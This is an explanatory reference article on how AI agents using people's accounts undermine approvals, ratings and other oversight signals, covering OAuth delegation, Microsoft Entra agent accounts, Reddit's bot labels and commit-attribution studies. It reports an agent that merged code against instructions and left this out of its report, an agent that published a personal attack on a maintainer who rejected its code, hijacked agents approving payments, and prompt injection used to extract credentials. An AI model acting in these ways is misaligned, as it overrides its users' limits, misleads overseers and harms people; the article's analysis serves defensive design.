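# Human-Only Oversight Signals When AI Agents Hold User Accounts

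## What does oversight rely on when it counts a signal as human?

Many systems are controlled using records of what people decided. A bank holds a transfer until the customer confirms it, and a software team holds a change until a colleague approves it. An online shop ranks its goods by buyers' star ratings, and AI companies train models on people's choices between two answers. An oversight signal is any act or record of this kind, such as an approval, rating, vote or report, that others rely on to check or steer a system. Most such signals now arrive through an online account, and the log shows only that the account acted. Anyone who treats the signal as human is assuming that a person was using the account, which used to be a fairly safe assumption. AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through software tools to carry out a task, can now use the same accounts as people, and the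 log can look the same whether a person or an agent acted.

Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, encountered this problem in September 2026. It required someone other than the author to approve each change to its product's code. GitHub, which hosts the code, recorded approvals of colleagues' work from the technical lead's account, but coding agents had submitted approvals through that account. In some cases the lead had already made the decision, and in others the lead had left it to the agent. Nobody recorded which approvals were which, and GitHub's record lists the account, code version, verdict and time but has no field for who made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the lead's account of the case, traces the problem to the assumption that an account stands for a person and concludes that nobody can now reconstruct the decisions.

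### What a login proves

An account is a service's record of a user, with permissions and a history of actions attached. A credential is whatever the service accepts as proof of who is acting, such as a password, token, key or logged-in session. Authentication means checking who is acting, and authorisation means deciding what they may do.

Authentication shows a service that somebody or something controls an account's credentials, but not that a person does. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the digital-identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that belongs to an account. The guidelines assume that the account belongs to a person. A "subject" can in general be an organisation, a device or software, but NIST defines it as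 a natural person for the purposes of these guidelines.

Most actions also happen some time after the check, and they reach the service through a few pieces of machinery:

- A passkey is a cryptographic sign-in key that a device stores and uses once its owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN.
- A session is the stretch of interaction between signing in and signing out, during which the user's software presents a secret in place of a fresh login.
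- A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to show whose access it carries.

Suppose an engineer signs in at 9 a.m. with a passkey, using a fingerprint to unlock it. According to the guide *Passkeys* from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, the server receives only an assurance that the check on the device succeeded, not the fingerprint itself. The service then opens a session, and the engineer's browser stores the session's secret. At 4 p.m. an approval arrives with that secret attached, and the service logs it under the engineer's name, but any evidence that a person was involved dates from the 9 a.m. sign-in.

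Identity engineers know about this gap, and NIST describes two measures that narrow it. "Authentication intent" requires the user to do something, such as press a button, so that malware on the device cannot sign in without the user's knowledge. "Reauthentication" confirms, during a long session, that the user is still there and still wants to be signed in. Both measures concern signing in and do not cover what the user, or the user's software, later approves.

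Delegation here means a person letting an agent act with some or all of that person's access. Engineers often use the word more strictly. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a technical standard for trading one token for another, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues contrast delegation with impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it acts as the person's representative. The token typically names both. Under impersonation, whoever receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from the person. A person may consent to either, so an agent that uses its owner's password with permission still leaves a record that looks like the owner's own activity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on agents and identity management, reports that the practice of giving agents personal and workplace credentials has spread quickly.

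The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide before a system may act. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommends it for steps too important to delegate, such as a large, irreversible payment. It also warns that a user who must approve many actions has little time for each and may lack the context to understand what each will do. A more basic difficulty is confirming that a human is in the loop at all, since the system usually relies on a signal that comes through an account.

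### Five facts behind the word "human"

"A human did this" can mean several things, and different signals need different ones. The following division is this reference's own:

- existence: a person is behind the account;
- uniqueness: each person has only one account;
- identity: it is a particular person, such as the finance director;
- presence: that person was there at the time of the action;
- decision: that person made the choice which the record expresses.

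A signal can establish some of these facts without the others. A pseudonymous reviewer with a single account shows that they are a real and unique person without revealing who they are. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta argues that online services should let people do this, proving only what the occasion requires. A manager who tells an agent to approve any change that passes its tests has decided on a policy but is absent when the agent approves each change. Whether that satisfies an oversight rule depends on the rule's purpose.

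The opposite case is a user who is present and correctly identified but taps "allow" out of habit. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals flood a phone with login prompts until its owner gives in and accepts one. Agents that ask for approval too often can unintentionally train their users to approve requests by habit. It is debatable whether such a tap is a decision. Decision is the hardest of the five to prove because it happens in the user's head, and services generally accept evidence of presence instead.

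The table marks what each of seven common signals needs to work. The marks are judgements, and some depend on how the recipient uses the signal.

| Signal | Existence | Uniqueness | Identity | Presence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code approval | yes | yes | yes | depends | yes |
| Payment confirmation | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Product rating | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Survey answer | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
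| Public comment | yes | if counted | depends | no | yes |
| Abuse report | if counted | if counted | no | no | if counted |
| Preference label used to train a model | yes | depends | no | yes | yes |

A code approval needs uniqueness because a rule requiring a second person's approval fails if one person controls both accounts. It needs presence only if the team refuses relayed decisions, a policy teams seldom write down. A bank can let one customer hold two accounts, but it needs to know which customer confirmed a payment.

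Surveys and preference labels (a person's choice of the better of two model outputs) need presence for a different reason: what they measure is a person's reaction to the thing in front of them. An agent that predicts its owner's answers, however accurately, supplies a prediction, and a researcher or an AI company that wanted predictions could have generated them without asking anyone. A product rating is more forgiving. A buyer can dictate it to an assistant, human or otherwise, as long as the opinion is the buyer's own. (It should also come from someone who has used the product, which none of the five facts covers.)

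Governments set up public comment systems to hear from citizens, so existence matters: there should be a person behind each comment. Filing an argument twice doesn't make it any weaker, so uniqueness matters mainly when an agency or newspaper counts how many people object. Identity matters when commenters rely on who they are, such as a doctor or a resident of the affected street. Abuse reports require the least. If a moderator reviews the reported post, it hardly matters whether software sent the report, but a platform that hides any post after fifty reports is relying on fifty different people having objected.

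### Why an account used to stand for a person

The internet has no built-in layer for establishing who anyone is, so platforms improvised. DiResta, a Georgetown researcher, recalls that Reddit had pseudonyms and reputation points, Facebook had a real-name policy, and Twitter tolerated bots while trying to limit spam. Sites also relied heavily on friction, using CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software, or asking for a phone number, which was harder to get than another email address. Outside high-stakes settings such as banking, these checks were meant to keep accounts roughly in line with people, and rarely to identify the person behind an account. That way, advertisers reached real customers and review sites could treat one account as one voice. In the terms above, platforms wanted to establish existence and uniqueness, and these checks did so approximately.

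The approximation held while automation was crude. Bots posted the same text repeatedly and could not keep up a conversation, so platforms could spot and remove most of them. Only a person could argue back, remember what the account had said last week and answer an unexpected question. Even a fraudulent account therefore had a person behind it if it was convincing, and running a thousand such accounts took a workforce. Labour costs limited the number of fake accounts, as an identity system would, although nobody had designed them for that purpose.

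Activity on an account was never certain proof that its owner, or any human, was behind it. Political bots were manufacturing fake trends by the mid-2010s, and people have always lent out passwords. Manji concedes that approving things through someone else's login is older than AI agents, as are rules that exist only on paper. On that account, agents mainly made old weaknesses cause failures far more often. That seems right about the mechanism, but it leaves out that when a human assistant wrongly approved something through the boss's login, an investigator could ask the assistant why, whereas when an agent does it, there may be no person who made the decision.

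That possibility follows from what agents are. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), defines them by their capability to decide and act autonomously with limited human supervision. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) uses nearly the same words and warns that third parties might not know when they are dealing with an agent. Shavit and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and decline to draw a line between agents and other AI systems, but their definition also includes limited supervision. People use agents so that they do not have to watch, and the old inference from account to person fails when the user is absent.

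DiResta names two kinds of breakdown. "Sybil collapse" happens when one person can field a thousand convincing agents, so systems that count people no longer count them accurately. It threatens existence and uniqueness, which ratings, petitions and comment dockets rely on. "Attribution collapse" happens when nobody can tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on behalf of a person, or instead of one. It undermines presence and decision, and is the more serious problem for approvals and payments, where a single false signal can be enough to cause harm. DiResta helped write the 2024 proposal for personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without showing which one. The diagnosis therefore comes from someone with a remedy in mind, but the distinction is useful whatever one thinks of that remedy.

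An agent's approval can still have value. Some companies have openly dropped the human requirement for part of their work. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of the proposed changes to the customer-service software company's two main codebases, and that over 19% are approved automatically with no human reviewer. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a system in which the web-hosting company's agent approves low-risk changes, while high-risk ones still wait for a person. Whether those reviews are good enough is debatable, but a reader who knows the policy is not misled about what an approval means. At Bashi AI, by contrast, the record showed a two-person control whether or not a second person had looked.

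### Impostors, authorised agents and agents that overstep

An agent can be behind a supposedly human signal in three different ways, and a check that works on one may not work on the others.

An impostor account is run by someone other than the person it presents, who does not exist. Meta took action against STOIC, an Israeli company that, as DiResta recounts, posted AI-generated comments through accounts posing as Canadian locals, students and African Americans. Such accounts violate the assumption of existence, and usually that of uniqueness too, because operators invent people in order to have many of them. Proof that a real and distinct person is behind each account would directly address both problems.

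An authorised agent acts for a real person, through that person's own account and with their consent. DiResta describes a group chat in which one member had given an agent access to his WhatsApp, and it began replying in his place. Others noticed that the style was off. When they asked, the agent acknowledged that it was a bot, and the moderator removed it and made the group humans-only. The account would have passed a test for existence, uniqueness or identity, but the group had lost the member's presence and cared about that. Another group might not have minded, as people often don't when an AI notetaker joins a video meeting for someone who could not come.

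An agent can also exceed its authority. At Bashi AI in August 2026, someone started an agent session for research and explicitly instructed it to report back and take no action, but it merged two changes into the code. The agent's report did not mention the merges, and the team found them through a routine query. The account had permission to merge, so anything using the account could merge, and only the agent's instructions prohibited it. Manji notes that GitHub's later protections, which block unapproved changes, still would not stop a session from merging an approved change that its instructions told it to leave alone.

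An outsider can cause the same result by hijacking an agent. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments or alter contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log. A real customer with a valid credential then appears to have made a decision that they did not make. Proof of personhood does not help because it does not show whether the customer made the decision.

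An outsider can't always tell whether a person intended what an agent did. Early in 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. Somebody had set the agent up and given it a grandiose written persona. Shambaugh had no way to find out whether that person wanted the attack, would have forbidden it, or had stopped paying attention, because he could not establish whose computer the agent was running on.

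Human and agent activity is easier to tell apart inside a company, because the employer issues the accounts and can give agents their own. NIST is starting with companies. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agent identities from human ones, and they ask the public how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when a human must authorise an action. They leave agents from outside, untrusted sources for later, but review sites, survey firms and public comment dockets have to deal with those agents now.

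## How do AI agents come to act through user accounts?

An agent can access an online service using a person's login, a token the person has granted it, or an account of its own. These methods can produce the same result but leave very different records. We can compare them using the example of a purchasing manager called Marta, whose agent accepts a supplier's quote on a procurement website at 16:02.

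### Borrowing a person's login

Marta can give the agent her password, which it types into the login form as she would. She can also let it use a browser where she is already signed in. The agent then needs no password, because the browser sends the session's secret whether she or the agent clicks the button. Either way, the website logs that marta@example.com accepted the quote at 16:02.

That entry identifies the account correctly but omits the agent. In effect, the agent is impersonating Marta. Jones and colleagues note that when a server issues an impersonation token, the impersonation may at least be visible to other parts of the identity system. This is unlikely with a borrowed login, because Marta made the arrangement privately and no server issued anything to the agent.

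An investigator might find traces of the agent elsewhere. If the agent runs on its vendor's servers, the network address may differ from Marta's usual one, but if it runs in her browser, the address and device are hers. Her chat history with the agent may show what she asked for, but Marta or the vendor holds it, and the procurement website has no access to it.

A borrowed login also lets the agent do everything Marta can do on the site, when it only needed to accept quotes. Revoking that access means changing her password or ending her session. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the language model inside an agent should never have access to credentials. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to reveal them by planting instructions in a web page it reads.

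### Granting the agent a token

OAuth, the system behind the familiar screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, lets Marta give an agent limited access without sharing her password. In the version that Kasselman and colleagues recommend for a person delegating to an agent, it works like this:

1. The agent sends Marta to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens for the procurement website.
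2. Marta signs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access that the agent has requested.
3. The server sends the agent a code. The agent returns the code, proves its own identity with its own credentials, and receives an access token.
4. The agent presents the token whenever it makes a request to the website.

The token's "sub" (subject) field identifies Marta, and its "client_id" field identifies the agent. The website can therefore log that the agent accepted the quote on Marta's behalf. She can later withdraw the agent's access and keep her own.

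It becomes harder to keep both names when one program calls another. Suppose the agent must also enter the purchase in an accounting system, which needs a different token. Under the token-exchange standard, the program asking for the new token must supply a "subject token", which represents the person on whose behalf it is asking. It may also supply an "actor token", which represents whoever will do the acting. If it supplies both, the server can issue a token with contents like these:

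```
{
  "sub": "marta@example.com",
  "scope": "purchases:create",
  "act": { "sub": "quote-agent@example.com" }
}
```

Here "sub" still identifies Marta, "scope" limits what the token allows, and "act" identifies the agent as the current actor. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the new token can put the second agent in "act" and nest the first one inside it, which records the history of the delegation. The accounting system must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor; earlier actors are included only for information. Another field, "may_act", identifies a party allowed to act for Marta, and the server can check it before issuing a token.

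All of this is optional. A request without an actor token can only produce impersonation. The resulting token identifies Marta alone, so the accounting system's log names only her, as it did with the borrowed login. Even when the server receives both tokens, the standard lets the server's policy decide whether to issue one that names both parties. If it does, the accounting system must still record both names. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, say that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently representing who delegated what to whom.

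A log that names both parties is good evidence that Marta's account authorised the agent at some point, but much weaker evidence that she was present at 16:02. The token-exchange standard allows for refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access after it expires, and lists the user's absence as a reason to issue one. Marta could be on a plane when her agent accepts the quote. Of the five facts, the token helps establish identity but not presence, and whether Marta decided on this particular quote depends on what she told the agent.

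### Giving the agent an account of its own

Companies have long had accounts for software. In Microsoft Entra, the directory where many organisations keep their staff accounts, a program normally has a "service principal", a record separate from people's user records. An agent also gets a record of this kind, which Microsoft calls its agent identity, and this is enough for many jobs.

An agent that is supposed to work as a member of a team needs a user account because, as Microsoft explains, some interfaces and resources accept only user identities. For example, Microsoft's office software provides a mailbox and chat to a user record once an administrator has assigned that record a licence. Microsoft therefore lets an organisation create an optional user account for the agent. With the right licences, the account has its own address, mailbox and file storage, and colleagues can mention it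 in a chat. Microsoft says it also appears in the organisation chart.

Each such account is permanently linked to one parent agent identity, and an agent identity can have only one such account. The agent identity comes from a "blueprint", a template that sets permissions and can serve many agents. To sign in, the agent gets a token for its agent identity, then uses that token to get another for the user account. The account can't have a password or a passkey, and Microsoft restricts interactive sign-in, so an employee can't simply log in as the agent. The account also can't hold privileged administrator roles.

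Many organisations require a second factor at sign-in, such as a code from a phone, and treat its use as a sign that a person was present. Agent user accounts have no second factor, so Microsoft exempts them from the requirement. A service built on the assumption that every user in the organisation has passed a second-factor check would be wrong about these accounts.

The directory marks the account as agentic, but the tokens issued for it carry the identity type "user". Microsoft designed it this way because services that require a user would otherwise refuse the agent. As a result, a service that checks only the identity type will not detect that the user is software.

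Microsoft also logs the activity of an agent's user account under user events, with a field, "agentType", that shows whether the user is an agent. A program that retrieves these logs through Microsoft's programming interface must send an extra instruction to receive the specific value for agent user accounts. Another set of logs, which covers requests to that interface, records these accounts simply as users, and Microsoft tells administrators to match the entries against sign-in records to identify the agents. Its guide *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that alerts and dashboards built before agents were introduced will miss them unless someone adds the new values.

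If Marta's agent accepts the quote from its own account, the procurement website logs the action under quote-agent@example.com. A reader who recognises that address as an agent's won't think Marta clicked the button. But the entry doesn't include Marta's name, so the reader has to look in the directory to find out which person was responsible.

An agent identity should have a sponsor. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) calls sponsors "a critical attribution mechanism" because they show who is responsible for an agent. According to documentation changes collected in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), as of July an organisation must name a sponsor when it creates an agent identity or a blueprint, but the agent's user account does not need its own. The agent identity's sponsor can disable or delete that identity, while a sponsor of the user account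 alone can request access for it but cannot change it. A sponsor can also be a group. Tracing an action from the user account to its parent identity may therefore lead to a department rather than a person. Even a named sponsor answers for the agent in general and may know nothing about that particular action.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to the user account when an organisation retires the agent. One page says that deleting the parent also deletes the account. The FAQ says the account stays in the directory, unable to sign in but not shown as disabled, until an administrator removes it manually. If the FAQ is right, a staff count based on user accounts could include agents that no longer exist.

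### How a rule for "all staff" admits an agent

Organisations usually give permissions to groups of accounts, and Microsoft Entra can fill a group automatically using a rule about the accounts' properties. In August 2026 Microsoft clarified that its rules for groups of users also apply to agent user accounts. An agent whose account matches a rule can join the group and receive whatever the group receives, including software licences, applications and shared files.

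Administrators had some reason to expect otherwise, because in June Microsoft still stated in its FAQ that such rules did not support targeting agents' user accounts. A reader could easily take this to mean that agents would be excluded.

Imagine a company with 200 employees, some outside contractors who have guest accounts, and a group called "All staff" with this rule:

`(user.objectId -ne null) -and (user.userType -eq "Member")`

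The account must exist in the directory, and its type must be "Member". An administrator would have added the second condition to exclude the contractors. Microsoft's *Add or remove group members automatically* shows how to make a similar exclusion by removing guests from an "All users" group so that members can have access to internal material. The company then creates an account of type "Member" for an invoicing agent.

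| Account | In the directory? | Type "Member"? | Joins "All staff"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | yes | yes | yes |
| Contractor with a guest account | yes | no | no |
| Invoicing agent | yes | yes | yes |

The rule works as written. It separates insiders from guests, and it dates from a time when every insider was a person. The agent can now open any file the company shares with all staff. If the company uses the same group for a staff vote, 201 accounts can vote although there are 200 employees, without anyone breaking a rule or faking anything.

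*Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* reports a test of this. Its author created an agent user in a demonstration directory and ran the same rule against the agent and an ordinary member, and both matched. Adding a third condition, that the account must have no agent blueprint, kept the person in and the agent out:

`-and (user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq null)`

The fix takes a minute, but someone has to apply it to every broad rule in the organisation, and it is easy to get wrong. A version that compares the blueprint field with an empty string (`""`) instead of `null` matched neither account, so an administrator who used it would empty the group without seeing an error.

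Entra keeps agents out of groups that can hold administrator roles, which blocks the most dangerous route. But Microsoft lets groups with automatically assigned members sponsor agents. Unless it keeps agents out of these sponsor groups, a company that names a broadly defined group as sponsor could end up with agents among those responsible for an agent.

### An agent with its own account and no known owner

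Anyone can set up an agent with its own accounts, and outside a company no directory ties those accounts to a responsible person. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a February 2026 blog post worked this way, using a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) notes that the account's profile displayed a row of crustacean emoji, a running joke among users of OpenClaw, the free software that ran the agent. The blog post also complained openly about discrimination against AI agents, so nobody had to work out whether a person had written the code.

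Shambaugh explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that Matplotlib's volunteers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-generated contributions, so the project required a human in the loop for any new code who could show that they understood the change. The agent's account offered no such person, and Shambaugh closed its request as a matter of routine. That decision was easy because the account was open about being artificial, but this openness didn't help him find out who was responsible after the agent published its attack on him.

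Later that month the operator came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) gives Shambaugh's account of what the operator said. The operator called the project a social experiment and had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine to keep personal data from leaking. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They supervised it with messages of a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

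Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an agent. As evidence that the agent had acted on its own, he cited 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them. However, the operator's story could have been invented, and the only activity record was the one on GitHub. That record is probably complete about which account did what and when, but it doesn't show whether a person directed or approved the attack. The AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown.

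If GitHub had required an Entra-style sponsor, Shambaugh would have had someone to ask. The next section covers whether a platform's own label for automated accounts would have helped.

### Standards for identifying agents

The published internet standard by Jones and colleagues already includes a field, "act", for naming an agent that acts for a person. Engineers have not agreed on when to fill it in or how to describe what they put there. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide the parts but no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, or to indicate what type of thing the actor is. A service that receives a name in the "act" field may therefore be unable to tell whether it belongs to a colleague, an ordinary program or an AI agent.

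McGuinness's proposal is an internet-draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit drafts, and each version expires within six months. The version of McGuinness's draft discussed here expired on 1 November 2026, and the May version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture on 19 November. The draft *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), published in July, combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents. None of these drafts is a standard that a service could require its customers to follow.

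The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has perhaps the broadest industry backing, with authors from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta, among others. It proposes no new protocol and treats an agent as a running program like any other, which should have a unique identifier and short-lived credentials that prove the identifier is its own. Under the draft, every audit record should include at least the agent, the person or system it acts for (if there is one), the action requested, whether the system allowed it, and the time. If Marta's procurement website had followed this list, its log would have named both her and the agent.

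The draft also says that a click on "yes" inside the agent's own window does not count as authorisation. The agent must turn that click into an approval at the authorisation server, for instance through a notification on the person's phone. The draft acknowledges that the existing protocol for such notifications fits badly when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task. It remains an individual, informational draft due to lapse on 7 January 2027, although the IETF's group on identity for running programs had it on the agenda in July. The group's work on the underlying credentials is further along. According to IETF minutes from the July meeting, that work was in final review, and the hope was to finish it before the November meeting.

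In the United States, NIST is still deciding how to approach agent identity. In a concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents, and left open whether a demonstration was the right product. Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports more than 600 formal responses in a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

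### Why people keep lending their logins

Finished standards alone would not stop agents from using people's logins. A borrowed login works immediately on almost any website a person can use, including those that have never offered tokens to outside software. It also gives the agent all of the person's existing access, so nobody has to work out which files the agent will need.

The alternatives take more work, even in a system built for agents. An organisation using Entra must permit a blueprint to create user accounts, pay for licences, and sometimes wait up to a day for a mailbox. Microsoft's frequently asked questions list further obstacles. Agent identities can't use single sign-on, which lets one company login open many workplace applications, so developers must connect the agent to each application through its programming interface, if it has one. Microsoft's usual process for asking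 an administrator to approve a program's access doesn't work correctly for agent identities, so users must contact an administrator themselves. An employee in a hurry can avoid these steps by letting the agent use a browser that is already open.

Some of these obstacles seem to exist because the product is new, and Microsoft may well remove them. The incentives are harder to change. The burden of giving an agent a separate identity falls on the employee and the IT department, while much of the benefit goes to people who later rely on the log, such as an auditor, a colleague, or another company. Marta already knows that her agent accepted the quote. The supplier might care a good deal whether she or the agent accepted it, but it has no say in how she signs in.

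Operators sometimes have their own reasons to give an agent separate accounts. The matplotlib agent's operator did so to protect personal data, and a company that has seen an agent misuse an employee's full access may decide that separate accounts are worth the licence fees. Services can encourage separation by offering tokens with narrow permissions, which make delegation easier than sharing a password. But a service can't require agents to use those tokens unless it can recognise an agent using a person's login, and the login alone doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using it.

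## How far can a platform's bot label be trusted?

Many platforms label the accounts that software runs. Readers can be fairly confident that an account with a bot label is automated, but they can infer very little from a missing label. An agent that uses a person's login looks like that person, and an agent whose operator never declared it may also look like a person. The best measurements of the problem come from code-hosting sites, where much of the agents' work is public and most of it can go unlabeled.

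### How an account gets its label

Reddit attaches its [App] label to accounts it issues for apps built on its Developer Platform, a toolkit for outside programmers. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), developers of other automated accounts that follow the rules can register them to receive the label.

Reddit may also infer from an account's behaviour that it is automated. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) gives the example of a volunteer moderator who runs a small script for repetitive tasks. If the account shows signs of automation, it could receive the label even though the moderator makes every comment, post and vote by hand in an ordinary browser. The label would be accurate, since the account does use automation, but readers could wrongly conclude that software had written the moderator's comments.

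A bot label that applies to a whole account can't show whether a person or an agent took a particular action. Marta, the purchasing manager in the previous section, shares her login with an agent, so the agent is using her account at 16:02 and she is using it at 16:10. A bot label would misdescribe what she does herself, but without one the agent's actions would look like hers.

A declared bot label is usually believable because it puts the account at a disadvantage. Readers may discount what a labelled account writes, and some communities turn such accounts away, as matplotlib did, so few people would pretend to be software. The same disadvantage discourages operators from labelling agents that they want to pass as people. Honest operators also leave agents unlabelled, often because they did not think to set up a separate account.

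### Reddit's checks on suspected accounts

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, announced the label on 25 March 2026 as part of a wider policy on automation. Global Dating Insights links the policy to a backlash over a 2025 University of Zurich study, which used undisclosed AI accounts to test their influence on controversial topics. Many users were upset to learn they had been talking to bots.

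Reddit wants its users to know when they are talking to a person and when they are not, according to the announcement quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. The label helps them recognize when they are not. Huffman said that anyone who sees it is "interacting with a machine, not a person", according to Social Media Today. That is a little too strong, because a human moderator who uses a script may also carry the label. An account without the label comes with no assurance that a person runs it.

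For unlabelled accounts, Reddit relies on removals and selective checks. It removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, a long-standing practice that the March policy did not change. It asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when the account's behaviour looks automated. Such requests will be "rare", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit has therefore not confirmed that most unlabelled accounts are human, because it has had no reason to check them.

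The first checks use methods built into people's devices, including Face ID and passkeys. Reddit is also considering World ID, a proof-of-personhood service covered later. A passkey check requires a physical action, so passing it is some evidence for two of the five facts: existence, and presence at the moment of the check. It does not support uniqueness because, as PPC Land points out, it does not show whether one person or several are behind a set of accounts. It also reveals little about the account's other activity. A person who lets an agent run an account most of the time can pass honestly, because there is a person behind it.

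Reddit partly accepts this. Huffman declined to set a sitewide rule against AI-written text, calling it "part of how people will communicate in the future", and left individual communities to make their own rules. Reddit is concerned with whether a post comes from a human's account, not whether that person wrote it. This is defensible for a discussion site, since people can use a model to express opinions they actually hold. But companies that mine Reddit's discussions for consumer opinion may assume more than the policy guarantees.

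Reddit reported in July that its systems prevented about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, 2026). It also cancelled nearly 2 million votes a day that it judged inauthentic (24matins, *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam*, 2026), which matters for oversight because votes help determine which posts people see. These counts of what Reddit's spam systems stopped do not show how much the systems missed, how many accounts Reddit asked to verify, or how many of the accounts that failed belonged to people. Those missing figures would also be needed to judge X, which introduced checks on flagged accounts in October 2026.

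### What missing labels hide in code

Code-hosting sites offer better evidence. A repository stores a project's code and its history. Each saved set of changes, called a commit, has an author's name and a short message. Contributors open a pull request to ask a project to accept one or more commits, which others can then review.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, describe a project in which the true authorship is known. AI agents translated a hundred-page mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. People set the goals, resolved discrepancies with the published proof and audited the result, but language models generated all 2,778 commits. The team then looked at what the commit history showed:

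| How the commit appears | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an agent-named account | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a human author's account, with an agent named as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| Under a human author's account, with no mark of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |

The correct human share of commits was zero, but a count based on account names alone would have given 83.3% (2,314 commits). Also checking the co-author lines would have lowered that to 71.6%.

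This happened because early in the project, agents ran on the developers' own computers and used the default credentials there for Git, the software that records commits. The team set up separate agent identities and co-author lines only later. It was not trying to hide anything, and it published the audit itself. The human names showed whose machine the agent had used, which would help anyone looking for a responsible person, but they were not evidence that the person had written the code.

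This is a single project, and an unusually automated one. To see how common the problem is, Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

- a dedicated bot account;
- a signature in the commit message;
- a tool's name added to a developer's own name;
- a configuration file that a coding agent uses.

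In samples checked by hand, every commit that matched a known bot account came from the agent. Matching on names that developers had altered was less reliable, with 78.9% of matches correct in one snapshot of the collection and 86.8% in a later one. A dedicated account is therefore strong evidence of automation, and stronger than a tag in a name.

The same search shows that a commit made without a bot account may still involve an agent. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looking up the bot account found 28,154 commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Including commits with Claude signatures in their messages raised the total to 850,157, so the account lookup had found only 3.3% of them. Some of the additional commits may be largely a person's work, because a signature can mean that Claude only helped. But Khosravani and Mockus treat the total as a minimum because it omits commits that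 carry no trace of the agent.

Some agents leave almost no trace in the commit history. In the December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had configuration files for GitHub Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of Copilot. A configuration file shows that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not which changes the agent made.

The agents a researcher finds also depend on where they look. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 commits in the census, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. They attribute the difference to how people use the tools. Codex often works through pull requests that the project compresses into a single commit when it accepts them, which can erase the agent's name, while Claude Code usually commits directly.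 A project that checks for agents when a pull request arrives may therefore find no trace of them in its permanent history.

### Recognising an agent by how it writes

If an agent leaves no label, a platform can try to recognise its work. Ghaleb (2026) tested this in *AgenTag* on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 listed as human in AIDev. Ghaleb removed giveaways such as co-author lines, links to the tools and the tools' names. The detector then had to rely on the wording of the pull request and its commits, the code, and features such as the number of files changed.

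Two numbers describe a detector's performance. Precision is the share of the items it flags that really are agents' work, and recall is the share of agents' work that it flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either precision or recall is very low. A detector with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of agents' work (a recall of 0.1) scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.55.

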